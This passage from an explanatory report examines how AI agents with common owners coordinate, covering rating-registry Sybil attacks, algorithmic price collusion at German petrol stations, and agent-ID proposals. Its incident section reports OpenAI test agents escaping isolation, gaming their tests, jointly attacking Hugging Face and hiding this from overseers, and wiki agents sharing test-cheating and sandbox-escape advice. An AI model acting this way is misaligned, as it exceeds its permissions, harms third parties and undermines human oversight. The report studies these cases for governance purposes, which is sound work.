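The registry's ban applies to wallets, not to the people or companies behind them. If a company keeps all 20 of its purchasing agents in one wallet, that wallet can't rate agent 3. But if agent 8 makes payments from its own wallet, and the company hasn't authorised that wallet to operate agent 3, agent 8 can rate agent 3 any number of times. The company doesn't have to hide anything to do this, but if it wants to hide the connection, it can open a new wallet, send it a few cents and submit the rating from there. Each new wallet can serve as another identity in a Sybil attack, and the registry has no authority that could identify who is behind it.

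It takes very few ratings to change an agent's score. The registry's summary function calculates a simple average. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and an owner wants to raise the average to a target *t* with ratings of 100, the number of ratings needed is

n × (t − m) / (100 − t),

rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four more ratings of 100 to reach 90. On Base, these would cost about one cent. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each blockchain needed only one.

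The registry doesn't limit ratings to a scale of 0 to 100, either. Some reviewers use the field for an agent's revenue in dollars, which the standard allows. Without a limit, one extreme rating can outweigh any number of honest ones. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. A company could also use a spare wallet to ruin a competitor's score this way.

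The standard is designed for buyers, or services working for them, to choose which reviewers to include rather than trust the raw average. This is sensible if a buyer already knows some reliable reviewers, but a buyer that doesn't has to work out for itself which reviewers are independent.

Evidence of a real transaction would help, but the registry doesn't require any. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain included neither a proof of payment nor a link to a completed task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the type of payment that agents there commonly use. Reviewers can attach a proof of payment, but the registry doesn't check it. Among Base ratings with a purported proof of payment, 92.6% came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence.

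Little money has been at stake so far. Among agents on Base whose income the researchers could trace, the median had received $0.70, which is still 259 times the cost of a rating. The study shows that ratings are cheap to manipulate, but it did not examine whether manipulated scores had led anyone to hire a bad agent.

### Moltbook's 17,000 owners

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents can post, comment, vote and collect "karma". It attracted a lot of attention in January 2026, when it reported 1.5 million registered agents. On 31 January, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz contacted its maintainer about a badly configured database that anyone on the internet could read and change. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the table of owners had only about 17,000 entries, or one for every 88 agents.

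That average is consistent with almost any distribution of agents among owners. If 16,990 of the owners had one agent each, the other ten would have had about 148,000 each. Moltbook didn't limit how fast a user could register agents, so one owner could have registered that many. One person may also have had several owner accounts. Each agent's record contained a token for claiming ownership, which suggests that some of the 1.5 million agents may never have had an owner in the table.

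The number also doesn't show who wrote the posts. Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that Moltbook "was largely humans operating fleets of bots", a line that Fortune (2026) repeated. Wiz showed that Moltbook could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script, and that a person could post as an agent by sending a simple web request. Wiz did not measure how many people had done so. Authorship is uncertain even when the listed owner is genuine. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that the database exposed the tokens agents used to prove their identity, so an outsider could have posted as any of them.

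The count is still good evidence that the number of agents on a platform is a poor measure of the number of independent participants. If 88 agents vote for a post on such a site, one person may own all of them. Unlike the ERC-8004 registry, Moltbook kept a list of owners and showed their Twitter handles on public profiles. A site with such a list could count votes by owner.

### German petrol stations

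Petrol stations can present the reverse problem, because sellers with different owners may use software that has learned to keep prices high. Q-learning programs and language models have done this in simulated shops. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs of it in real petrol prices.

Germany is a good place to look because petrol stations there must report every price change to a public authority. A 2021 draft of the study describes data on about 16,000 stations from 2016 to 2018. The stations' margin, which is the price of a litre minus value added tax and the regional wholesale price, averaged 8.3 cents.

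Stations don't disclose whether they use pricing software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), an article summarising the final version of the study, lists four signs: how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it followed competitors, and how strongly its price responded to oil prices and to local weather. If at least two of these changed abruptly within four weeks, the researchers classified the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them around the summer of 2017, when trade publications reported that the software had become widely available.

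Comparing adopters with other stations would be misleading, because well-managed stations may be more likely to buy the software and also earn more for other reasons. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from how many of its brand's other stations had adopted. If many had, head office had probably offered training or subsidies, which would make the remaining stations more likely to adopt too. Head office is unlikely to have based that decision on conditions at one particular station. The researchers used only these predicted differences in adoption to try to separate the software's effect from that of good management.

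They treated each postcode as a market. In the 2021 draft, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38%, in two-station markets where both stations adopted the software, but did not change where only one did. Average margins also did not change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode. If the software had merely predicted demand better, it should have helped those stations too.

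In the first version of their study, Assad and co-authors estimated that margins rose by 28% in two-station markets, a figure that still circulates. In the final version, margins rose by almost 40% in markets with two or three stations if all of them adopted, and by about 15% across adopters in general. Every version found no change in margins in two-station markets where only one station adopted.

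The timing also resembles that in the experiments. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the programs, which might be how long the programs needed to learn. Once both had adopted them, each station became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow an increase.

Nobody outside the companies knows whether neighbouring petrol stations were using the same program. Harrington (2024), discussing software that competitors buy from one developer, writes that stations across Germany widely adopted a product from the Danish company a2i Systems. A German trade magazine reported in 2017 that the product was on sale there, but a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in the German market. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to survey which software stations use, because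 a shared supplier raises different legal questions from separate programs that learned the same behaviour.

The data don't show who owns each station either. Brands own some and franchisees own others, so some neighbouring stations may have had a single owner, which could lawfully coordinate their prices. Nothing suggests that this was common enough to explain the result.

Other studies, several of which Lee reviews, suggest that the effect depends on the market and on what the software does. Brown and MacKay (2023) found that prices can rise for all sellers when only some have faster pricing technology, whereas in Germany prices rose only when both stations adopted pricing software. Musolff (2022) found price changes on Amazon that were consistent with tacit collusion. But *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) reports evidence that prices may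 be lower when algorithms also bid for adverts. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) found only limited evidence that a pricing algorithm encouraged collusion in a laboratory experiment where people could choose whether to use it.

The closest field evidence on buying rather than selling comes from online advertising, where companies often hire an intermediary to bid for ad space. According to the 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues, Decarolis and Rovigatti (2019) found that advertisers paid less when they shared an intermediary, at the platform's expense. A contractor that runs purchasing agents for ten clients could similarly reduce what suppliers are paid.

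### What outside observers can't see

Public records rarely show intent. When a station cuts its price straight after a competitor does, its software may have learned that responding this way discourages undercutting, or a manager may have switched on a price-matching option. Shell, for example, had promised since 2015 to match nearby prices for customers with its loyalty card. The German results held when the researchers left out Shell stations and their direct competitors, but other stations could have chosen similar settings without announcing them.

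Wallets are even harder to connect to people. Xiong and colleagues chose not to link addresses to real identities for ethical reasons, and in many cases they probably couldn't have.

A blockchain also doesn't record who or what used a key to sign a rating. It could have been a person, a short script or an AI agent that had decided by itself to help another. Since reviewers don't have to be registered agents, few of the flagged reviewers may have been AI agents. The evidence is somewhat better for petrol stations, because software companies say that most customers let the programs run without intervening, and one says 80–90% keep the default settings. But these companies are describing products they sell, and their statements don't show what any particular station did.

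To settle such questions, an investigator would need the owner's instructions, the agents' logs and the owner's contracts with its suppliers. Researchers using public data have none of these.

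## Reported cases of coordinated agents and accounts

Outsiders who notice wallets or accounts acting together usually can't tell whether an owner directed them. The companies that run AI models can see more, because they have their customers' payment details and their own agents' logs. In 2026, two of these companies reported large-scale coordination. Anthropic accused three competitors of using thousands of accounts to copy the abilities of its model Claude. OpenAI reported that its own agents had worked together to attack another company, although nobody had told them to.

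### Thousands of accounts serving three companies

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is about distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distilled Claude, which Anthropic does not offer commercially in China. They generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

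| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence that pointed to the company |
|---|---:|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Request data led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Request data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Request data and technical traces, plus timing that matched its public product plans |

The developers got access through proxy services, which resell the use of AI models. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

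Anthropic describes accounts, not agents, and simple scripts could have sent the requests. But per-account limits have the same weakness as per-agent limits.

In a later case, the accounts could each have looked ordinary. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed the Chinese technology company Alibaba for 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, fewer than a busy programmer might have. Some accounts were surely more active, but a usage limit low enough to stop the average account would also have stopped many honest customers.

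The content of a single request may not be enough to detect coordination. Anthropic gives an example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which any business might want. The prompt became suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.

Anthropic had to connect the accounts to one another and then to a company. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. When Anthropic released a new model, the MiniMax accounts redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made them harder to recognise as a group. To identify the companies, Anthropic compared IP addresses, data attached to the requests and other technical traces. In some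 cases, other businesses had seen the same activity on their own systems.

Some of these signs alone are no stronger evidence than a shared funder in the ERC-8004 registry. Together they are more convincing, but Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the underlying records. The company also competes with those it accused and used the case to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips to China.

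DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. China's Ministry of Commerce has since responded to similar American accusations about a Moonshot model released in July 2026. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, it said that US threats of sanctions "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies train on the answers of Chinese models.

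In September, three US security agencies made a broader accusation, that Chinese companies route millions of requests to American models through different accounts and platforms (CyberScoop, *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*). China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. But The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that the ministry did not address the specific claims about six named companies, and that none of the six is publicly known to have responded to them. The agencies' advisory supports Anthropic's general account, although no court has tested it.

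Even if Anthropic's account is accurate, the 20,000 accounts in the proxy network don't have a single owner in the usual sense. The proxy service could open and close them, but the developers using them chose their own prompts and benefited from the results. Anthropic has good reason to monitor the whole network together, but much less reason to blame one customer, such as MiniMax, for what the others asked.

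### Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent had its own task and was supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

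In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events from the messages and from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they looked for another way to get a passing score. One of them started what became the main board by asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined it.

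About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived that had the same task as the founder but a much larger remaining budget. The founder gave it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The new agent reasoned that it should find a way to delegate, "not own everything", and sent out hundreds of assignments. While it was active, it issued about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its work often passed parts of it on to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments that originated with this coordinator.

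Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them. The coordinator therefore assigned some long-running agents to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One agent agreed to such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to "please honor commit", arguing that it had little left to lose and that the result could help hundreds of others. The first agent apparently went ahead. A different agent gave in despite still having a very large budget, after concluding that its own chances were probably already poor.

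The agent that first proposed a certain kind of risky experiment, however, prepared to run it but backed out after deciding that the danger to its own task was too great.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this joint work. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% soon took part. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the motives of 100 participants that joined around the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. Of these, 97 wanted information about how OpenAI scored the tests. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. Most therefore seem to have expected some benefit for their own tasks, even if they also cared about other agents' tasks.

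All of these agents had the same thin identity, OpenAI's. The bargaining and the pressure suggest that they did not also share a thick identity, even though some gave up their own tasks for others, since agents that cared only about the group's success would not have needed persuading.

The agents also got in each other's way. They invented rules for shared work, such as naming one agent the owner of a file, asking others to hold off and allowing any agent to veto a plan. These rules sometimes worked. When the owner of a missing file fell silent, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and replaced the file. The owner later thanked the teammate. Another time, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto its plan and went ahead when nobody answered. Another agent found that someone had overwritten its work despite its request to hold.

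Agents could also impersonate each other, because any agent could post under any name. After one agent accidentally posted as another and set off an unwanted action, some began signing their messages with secret keys. At least 19 agents published public keys and together sent 429 signed messages. As Douceur's analysis implies, the signatures could not show whether two names belonged to different agents. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

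Few of the agents objected, which may be the most worrying result for a company that wants its agents to watch each other. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found one that refused to take part, and another that vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to data. In all the transcripts, they found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the group, and none in which it did. In experiments, teams of agents have checked their work less than single agents do, and this incident suggests that agents may also keep quiet about misconduct they notice.

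### An earlier message board on a German wiki

A few months earlier, OpenAI agents had used DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki, in a similar way. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that agents then made more than 15,000 edits in roughly two months, sharing advice on how to cheat in OpenAI's tests. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, discovered this from the wiki's edit history.

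The researchers believe these were not the agents that later attacked Hugging Face. The wiki agents had permission to use the web, so they did not have to escape from an isolated system (Fortune, 2026). When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent left advice for the others on a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had noticed and shut the agents down. OpenAI later called the incident misalignment, meaning that its models had failed to follow human intentions.

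Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 3,700 names, all of which the agents chose themselves. The number of agents could be higher or lower, since one agent could have used several names and several agents could have shared one. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but this is weak evidence of ownership because anyone can call an account "OpenAIResearcher". OpenAI's own admission is much better evidence.

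Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that volunteers searching for similar sites found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, but could not trace most of it to any company. Much of the activity also lacks independent confirmation.

Clark (2026) argues in *Import AI 472* that more capable agents will increasingly find their own ways to communicate, and that this could make it easier for them to develop goals their developers did not intend. The two OpenAI incidents fit this prediction, though both involved one developer's agents in a single year.

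### Whose purpose the agents served

The Anthropic and OpenAI cases both support monitoring agents or accounts as a group. A request for data analysis looks harmless until Anthropic compares it with thousands of others. The transcript of one OpenAI agent might show only that it did a small job for a peer, and an investigator would have to combine many transcripts to see who had assigned the job and why.

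Investigators may even need to combine the records of different companies. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without publicly tying it to OpenAI. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face then confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that traces of OpenAI's systems had appeared in its own investigation.

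But only the first kind of case is evidence that the owner wanted what the group did. If Anthropic's account is correct, the accounts asked for what the accused developers needed, and MiniMax's switched to something more valuable as soon as it became available. OpenAI's agents disobeyed instructions to solve each task by one specified method. They often recognised this in their reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded that the attack was part of its task. OpenAI also had little to gain, since cheating would have made its test results useless.

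A presumption of decisive influence, like the one in Akzo Nobel, would lead to the wrong conclusion about OpenAI's purpose. It could still sensibly determine who should pay for the damage, since Hugging Face had no control over the tests.

OpenAI also had warnings before the attack. In May, agents had left each other notes on the same kind of internal service. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to tests in which agents were using the service as a message board, but the employees on duty advised that there was no need to stop them. The agents' activity overloaded the service on 4 July, and it failed. OpenAI replaced it and resumed the tests on 7 July, before its incident-response leaders understood how much the agents were communicating. A victim could cite these warnings to argue that OpenAI was careless, without having to show that it intended an attack.

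Helmut Leitner, who provides hosting for DseWiki, told Reuters that it was important not to blame the AI, which was only doing what it was created to do.

The difference in purpose also affects sanctions. Banning the company makes sense if it directed the accounts, but OpenAI grouped its own agents by model. It shut down every workload that used the family of research models behind most of the attack, and later stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it, but it did not withdraw all of its agents. That was reasonable if the cause was how those models had been trained, as the board's earlier history suggests. OpenAI erased the messages on the old board when it replaced the internal service on 6 July, but agents were communicating through the new one by 8 July.

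An outsider often can't tell whether an owner told its agents to coordinate. Suppose a company's purchasing agents split the $60,000 machinery order, and the company claims it didn't tell them to. The marketplace can add up the orders whether or not the claim is true. Before it punishes the company for deliberate evasion, it should ask for the agents' instructions and messages, and check whether the company knew about earlier splits and let them continue. An owner that repeatedly profits from coordination it says it didn't authorize, and never stops it, has a much weaker excuse than one that loses by it.

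### Ownership, training and surroundings

OpenAI's agents had much in common besides their owner, so shared ownership may not explain why they cooperated. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran on one research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other abilities. OpenAI did part of that training while an earlier message board was in use. The agents also worked on the same set of tests and shared an internal service, and some had identical tasks.

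Any of these could explain the cooperation just as well as shared ownership could. The remaining agents, about 5%, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public, so agents did not need to share a model to join in. But both models came from the same developer, and the agents on GPT-5.6 Sol arrived at a board that others had already filled with advice and requests.

To learn how much shared ownership contributes to coordination, researchers would need to see how agents that share an owner respond to a stranger's agents on the same board. An open wiki might have allowed this comparison, since anyone's agents could have posted there. But on most of the other sites that volunteers have found, nobody knows who ran the agents, so we can't tell whether agents with different owners helped each other.

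OpenAI did not want its agents to work together on these tests, but it had trained its main research model to work with other agents, which also complicates the claim that the coordination was unsanctioned. Wijk and colleagues report that one researcher thought this training might explain why agents accepted assignments from one another. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose during training.

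### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out both the message boards that agents had used during training in May and the continued attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from what they published. They say they noted any removals that were important to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

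The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the main board, and about 7% of them contained passages that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. The message counts are therefore more reliable than the classification of motives, which the investigators had no time to check in detail.

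Critics quoted by Nolan think the arrangement was inadequate. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued that OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. US Representative Greg Casar objected to the limited scope. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that groups such as METR depend on the companies they investigate for future access. These criticisms apply more to the questions the investigators could not pursue, such as how often this had happened before, than to whether the agents coordinated, which OpenAI itself confirms.

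No one can calculate from these cases how common coordination is. The figure of more than 90% covers only agents that were already active on the board. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the board. Anthropic did not disclose how many groups of accounts it examined or how often it mistook unrelated customers for a coordinated group. Investigators can also report only the coordination they discover, and agents that post messages on a public wiki are easier to discover than agents that don't. One of the researchers who studied the wiki told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

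## Proposals for linking agents to their owners

OpenAI could confirm that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were its own because it had their logs. A marketplace that wants to put a company's 20 purchasing agents under one spending limit has no such logs and needs to know who owns the agents before they start buying. Most proposals would therefore link every agent to a verified owner. The payment system AgentValve instead limits how much fake identities can steal, without identifying who controls them. Arbel and colleagues would also let groups of agents own property and be sued.

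### What an agent ID proves

At its simplest, an agent ID is a serial number for one agent instance. Chan and colleagues would let it carry other information, such as certificates about the agent and the verified legal identity of whoever is responsible for it. The agent can sign its orders with a secret key, so the marketplace can check each signature against the ID.

Existing tools can partly link agents to their owners. If an agent logs in through its owner's account, the supplier knows whose account it is. But Chan and colleagues point out that each login covers only one service, so logins can't connect what an agent does at two suppliers, or connect an agent to the helpers it creates. IP addresses are even less reliable, because they change and several users may share one.

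A valid signature shows only that the sender had the key. Someone may have stolen it, or the owner may have replaced the model since registering the agent. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a system that tries to rule out both. The operator passes a biometric check, and the agent supplies a mathematical proof that it is running the registered program. Its developers built and evaluated a prototype.

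In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) add a record of how the agent normally behaves, so that a secretly replaced model would stand out, and a time-limited authorisation for each agent from a responsible person. Their formal proofs for the design assume, among other things, that standard cryptography is secure.

None of this shows who benefits from what the agent does. A company that wants 20 spending limits could pay 20 acquaintances to register one agent each, and every passport, fingerprint and signature would be genuine. The marketplace can make this more expensive by holding the registered owner liable for the agent's debts. Someone who would lend their name for $50 might refuse if it could cost them $10,000, although this won't deter people with no money to lose.

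### Agents that create other agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose requiring every agent to have a verified owner before it can enter the market. A central directory would hold each agent's cryptographic ID and link it to the legal identity of its owner. The same rule would apply to agents that other agents create.

One proposal is to have each agent sign the IDs of the agents it starts. Suppose a company's agent starts five helpers to compare quotes on a marketplace. The company signs the agent's ID and the agent signs each helper's ID, so the marketplace can trace the signatures back to the company and count the helpers' purchases towards its limit. If the agent instead hires a helper from another firm, the helper's ID also has to record whom it is working for, because its purchases should count towards the company's limit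 even though the other firm owns it.

OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with Google" buttons, works well when an owner passes authority to one agent. But Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no standard in use could verify a chain in which agents pass that authority on to other agents. They add that each step should narrow the permissions and never widen them. Even that rule isn't enough for spending limits. If an agent may spend $10,000 and gives each of its five helpers permission to spend $10,000, no helper has more authority than the agent, but together they can spend $50,000. To keep the total within $10,000, the helpers have to draw on one shared allowance.

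Tomašev and colleagues would also require an agent to put down a deposit before it accepts high-stakes work. The agent would lose the deposit if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. They acknowledge that someone still has to build and evaluate prototypes of such markets.

### Who can require an ID

Whether anyone can require agents to have IDs depends on who governs the environment where they meet. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers. In the simplest, one organisation governs every agent, so a list is enough. In the middle tier, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, as on a marketplace, and the operator can make registration a condition of membership. The third tier is the open internet, where nobody can force an agent to identify itself. The company's 20 agents are in the middle tier while they trade on the marketplace,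 but they enter the open one when they search the web for new suppliers.

For the open tier, Reid and colleagues suggest three controls against Sybil attacks:

- **Proof of personhood** gives each human being at most one basic credential.
- **Owner binding** links every agent to a person in a way that other agents can check, so they can see when several agents have the same owner.
- **Behavioural detection** looks for groups of fake identities in account data and conduct, as online shops do to find fake reviews.

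Proof of personhood works poorly for companies because it counts people rather than owners. A company with 500 employees could register each of its 20 agents under a different employee's credential. The usual checks of state documents, phone numbers or credit cards are also hard to scale. Owner binding fails when an owner registers agents through nominees. Behavioural detection may catch nominees, since their agents might share a funding source or delivery address, but it can also flag honest, unrelated owners, as the wallets in the ERC-8004 registry showed.

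Agent IDs require an issuer that others trust, and in August 2026 Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted one. They compare the gap with the one that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. A commercial platform can issue IDs to its own agents, but it has little reason to do so for agents that people run on their own computers. Cancelling an ID is also difficult, because no reliable method exists for notifying everyone who might check it. Current systems therefore make IDs expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

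An issuer can also do its job badly. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, which certified the privacy policies of websites but often didn't check them. Edelman (2009) found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

Banks and card companies may be better placed to link agents to their owners, since they already know their customers. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which started in Australia in January 2026, lets some cardholders authorise an agent to buy things for them. According to Reid and colleagues, the shop and the banks involved can all recognise that an agent made the purchase. But the shop may still not know which agents have the same owner.

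### Fifty endorsements from one firm

Suppose a dishonest repair firm joins the marketplace with one repair agent and 50 other agents that praise it. A furniture chain's purchasing agent reads the praise and considers paying $4,000 for a repair.

With owner-bound IDs, the marketplace checks the signature on each endorsement and looks up the endorser's owner. Because the 50 endorsers and the repair agent have the same owner, it ignores the endorsements. The chain's agent now sees a supplier with no independent recommendations and can refer the order to a person. If it pays anyway and the repair isn't done, the marketplace knows which owner the chain should sue.

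But if the firm has registered the 50 agents through nominees, the marketplace finds 50 separate owners and counts every endorsement in full. Such a system offers little protection once someone has deceived the issuer.

### Limiting losses without knowing the owner

Zhang and colleagues designed AgentValve for blockchain markets, where no authority checks identities. It records how much money each agent is prepared to risk on each of the others, rather than counting endorsements. These amounts are based mainly on successful past payments.

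Suppose the chain's agent has made $5,000 of satisfactory purchases from a parts dealer, so it trusts the dealer up to $5,000. The dealer has bought $3,000 worth of small repairs from the dishonest firm, which did them properly to build up trust, so the dealer trusts the firm's repair agent up to $3,000. The chain's agent has never dealt with the firm, so it has to rely on the dealer's trust. AgentValve refuses the $4,000 payment because it exceeds the dealer's $3,000 limit for the firm.

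A payment of $2,000 would go through. AgentValve transfers the money and reserves $2,000 of trust on both links, so that nobody else can rely on the same trust in the meantime. What happens next depends on the chain's rating:

| Rating | Effect on the two links | New direct trust in the firm |
|---|---|---:|
| Good | AgentValve releases the $2,000 on both | $2,000 |
| Neutral, or none before the deadline | AgentValve releases the $2,000 on both | $0 |
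| Bad | Both permanently lose $2,000 | $0 |

After a bad rating, the dealer trusts the firm with only $1,000. The chain's trust in the dealer also falls, to $3,000, because the chain relied on the dealer's judgment.

The firm's 50 other agents make no difference. They can declare a million dollars of trust in each other, but any payment from an honest agent still has to pass through the dealer's $3,000 link. Zhang and colleagues prove the general rule:

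possible loss at any one time ≤ total trust that honest agents place in dishonest ones

Using nominees doesn't help either, since the rule holds whoever owns the dishonest agents.

A new seller can get started by paying a nonrefundable fee. In return, one of a few founding members, which the system assumes to be honest, gives it trust equal to the fee. A seller therefore gains nothing by splitting into several identities, since ten new identities with $100 of trust each cost $1,000, the same as one with $1,000.

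A hostile buyer could still destroy trust between honest agents by paying for good services and rating them as bad. AgentValve limits this damage by capping the number of links in a payment's path. With a cap of H links, each dollar the attacker pays to honest sellers can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of that trust. With a cap of six, $1,000 could destroy up to $5,000 of trust. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may cost less than it appears, because a seller might refund the money.

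A prototype of AgentValve ran on a local copy of the Ethereum system, using a trust network built from about six months of real transactions. The test then introduced as many as 10,000 fake identities. When payment limits depended on the number or value of good reviews, the possible loss grew in proportion to the number of fakes, but with AgentValve it did not grow. Approving a common payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21.

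The bigger problem was that AgentValve rejected many honest payments. In a sample of 100, 44 had no route with enough trust, however many links were allowed. AgentValve approved only 50 even when paths could have up to ten links. It approved all the payments in a much denser artificial network with 8,192 members, so the design might work well in a mature market but badly in a new one, where buyers most need protection from strangers.

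The rule also limits only the losses possible at any one time. If the chain doesn't notice a bad repair before the rating deadline, AgentValve restores the trust, and the firm can cheat the next customer. A hostile buyer can also tie up other members' trust by making repeated payments without rating them.

A cheated buyer cannot use AgentValve to find out whom to sue. It also does not total an honest company's spending, because each of the company's 20 agents has its own trust record. A marketplace could sensibly use AgentValve to protect buyers from unknown sellers, but it would still need IDs to enforce a combined spending limit.

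### Grouping agents without naming the owner

Requiring IDs reduces privacy. It takes away anonymity, and Chan and colleagues warn that leaked ID records could show attackers which agents are worth attacking and which websites those agents use most. Attackers could then plant malicious instructions on those websites.

The marketplace doesn't always need to know the name of an agent's owner. Chan and colleagues mention credentials that reveal only that a real person is responsible for an agent, and Reid and colleagues describe ways for an agent to prove that it has enough money without disclosing its balance. Similarly, an agent could prove that it has the same owner as another agent without revealing who the owner is.

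An issuer would check each owner once and give it a single secret number. When the owner registers an agent on a marketplace, software would combine the secret with the marketplace's name to produce a code, along with a cryptographic proof that the issuer approved the secret. All of the owner's agents would share one code on that marketplace and have a different shared code on every other marketplace. If an owner registered 20 agents, the marketplace would give them one spending limit and ignore their praise for each other, without ever learning the owner's name.

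These codes would be enough for limits and for vouching, but a seller with an unpaid bill needs the owner's name, so the issuer or another intermediary would still have to keep a record that connects codes to names. The codes also make it impossible to add up what an owner buys on different marketplaces. The method doesn't stop owners from using nominees, because each nominee would get a separate secret. And if only one manufacturer in the region buys a certain kind of steel, it will be identifiable from its orders.

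Hiding the name could also make it harder for agents to coordinate, if the marketplace keeps the codes from them too. If agent 8 can see that it has the same owner as agent 3, it may check agent 3's order less strictly. Competing sellers' agents might also find it easier to keep prices high if they can see which firm cut its price and retaliate against all of that firm's agents.

The evidence for this is indirect, since the experiments on self-labels didn't use labels showing a common owner. But a marketplace can easily avoid the risk by keeping the ownership data private and publishing only the corrected ratings. Agents inside one company may recognise each other anyway, through shared files or delivery addresses.

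### Large firms under one limit

A single limit per owner restricts large firms more than small ones. A company with 20 busy agents could reach a $10,000 limit before noon, while a one-person workshop may never reach it. This gives the company another reason to hide which agents it owns.

The right fix depends on why the limit exists. If it protects sellers against unpaid bills, the marketplace could raise it for owners that leave a deposit. A company that deposits $90,000 could spend $100,000 without review, and sellers would risk no more than they do with the workshop. If the limit is meant to stop one buyer from cornering a scarce material, it is supposed to restrict large firms more, and a deposit shouldn't exempt them.

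Deposits would be a bad way to decide how much an owner's endorsements count, because a rich owner could buy influence over the ratings. A company could earn separate treatment for some of its agents by showing that they meet conditions for independence like those that futures and securities regulators set.

### Companies run by AI agents

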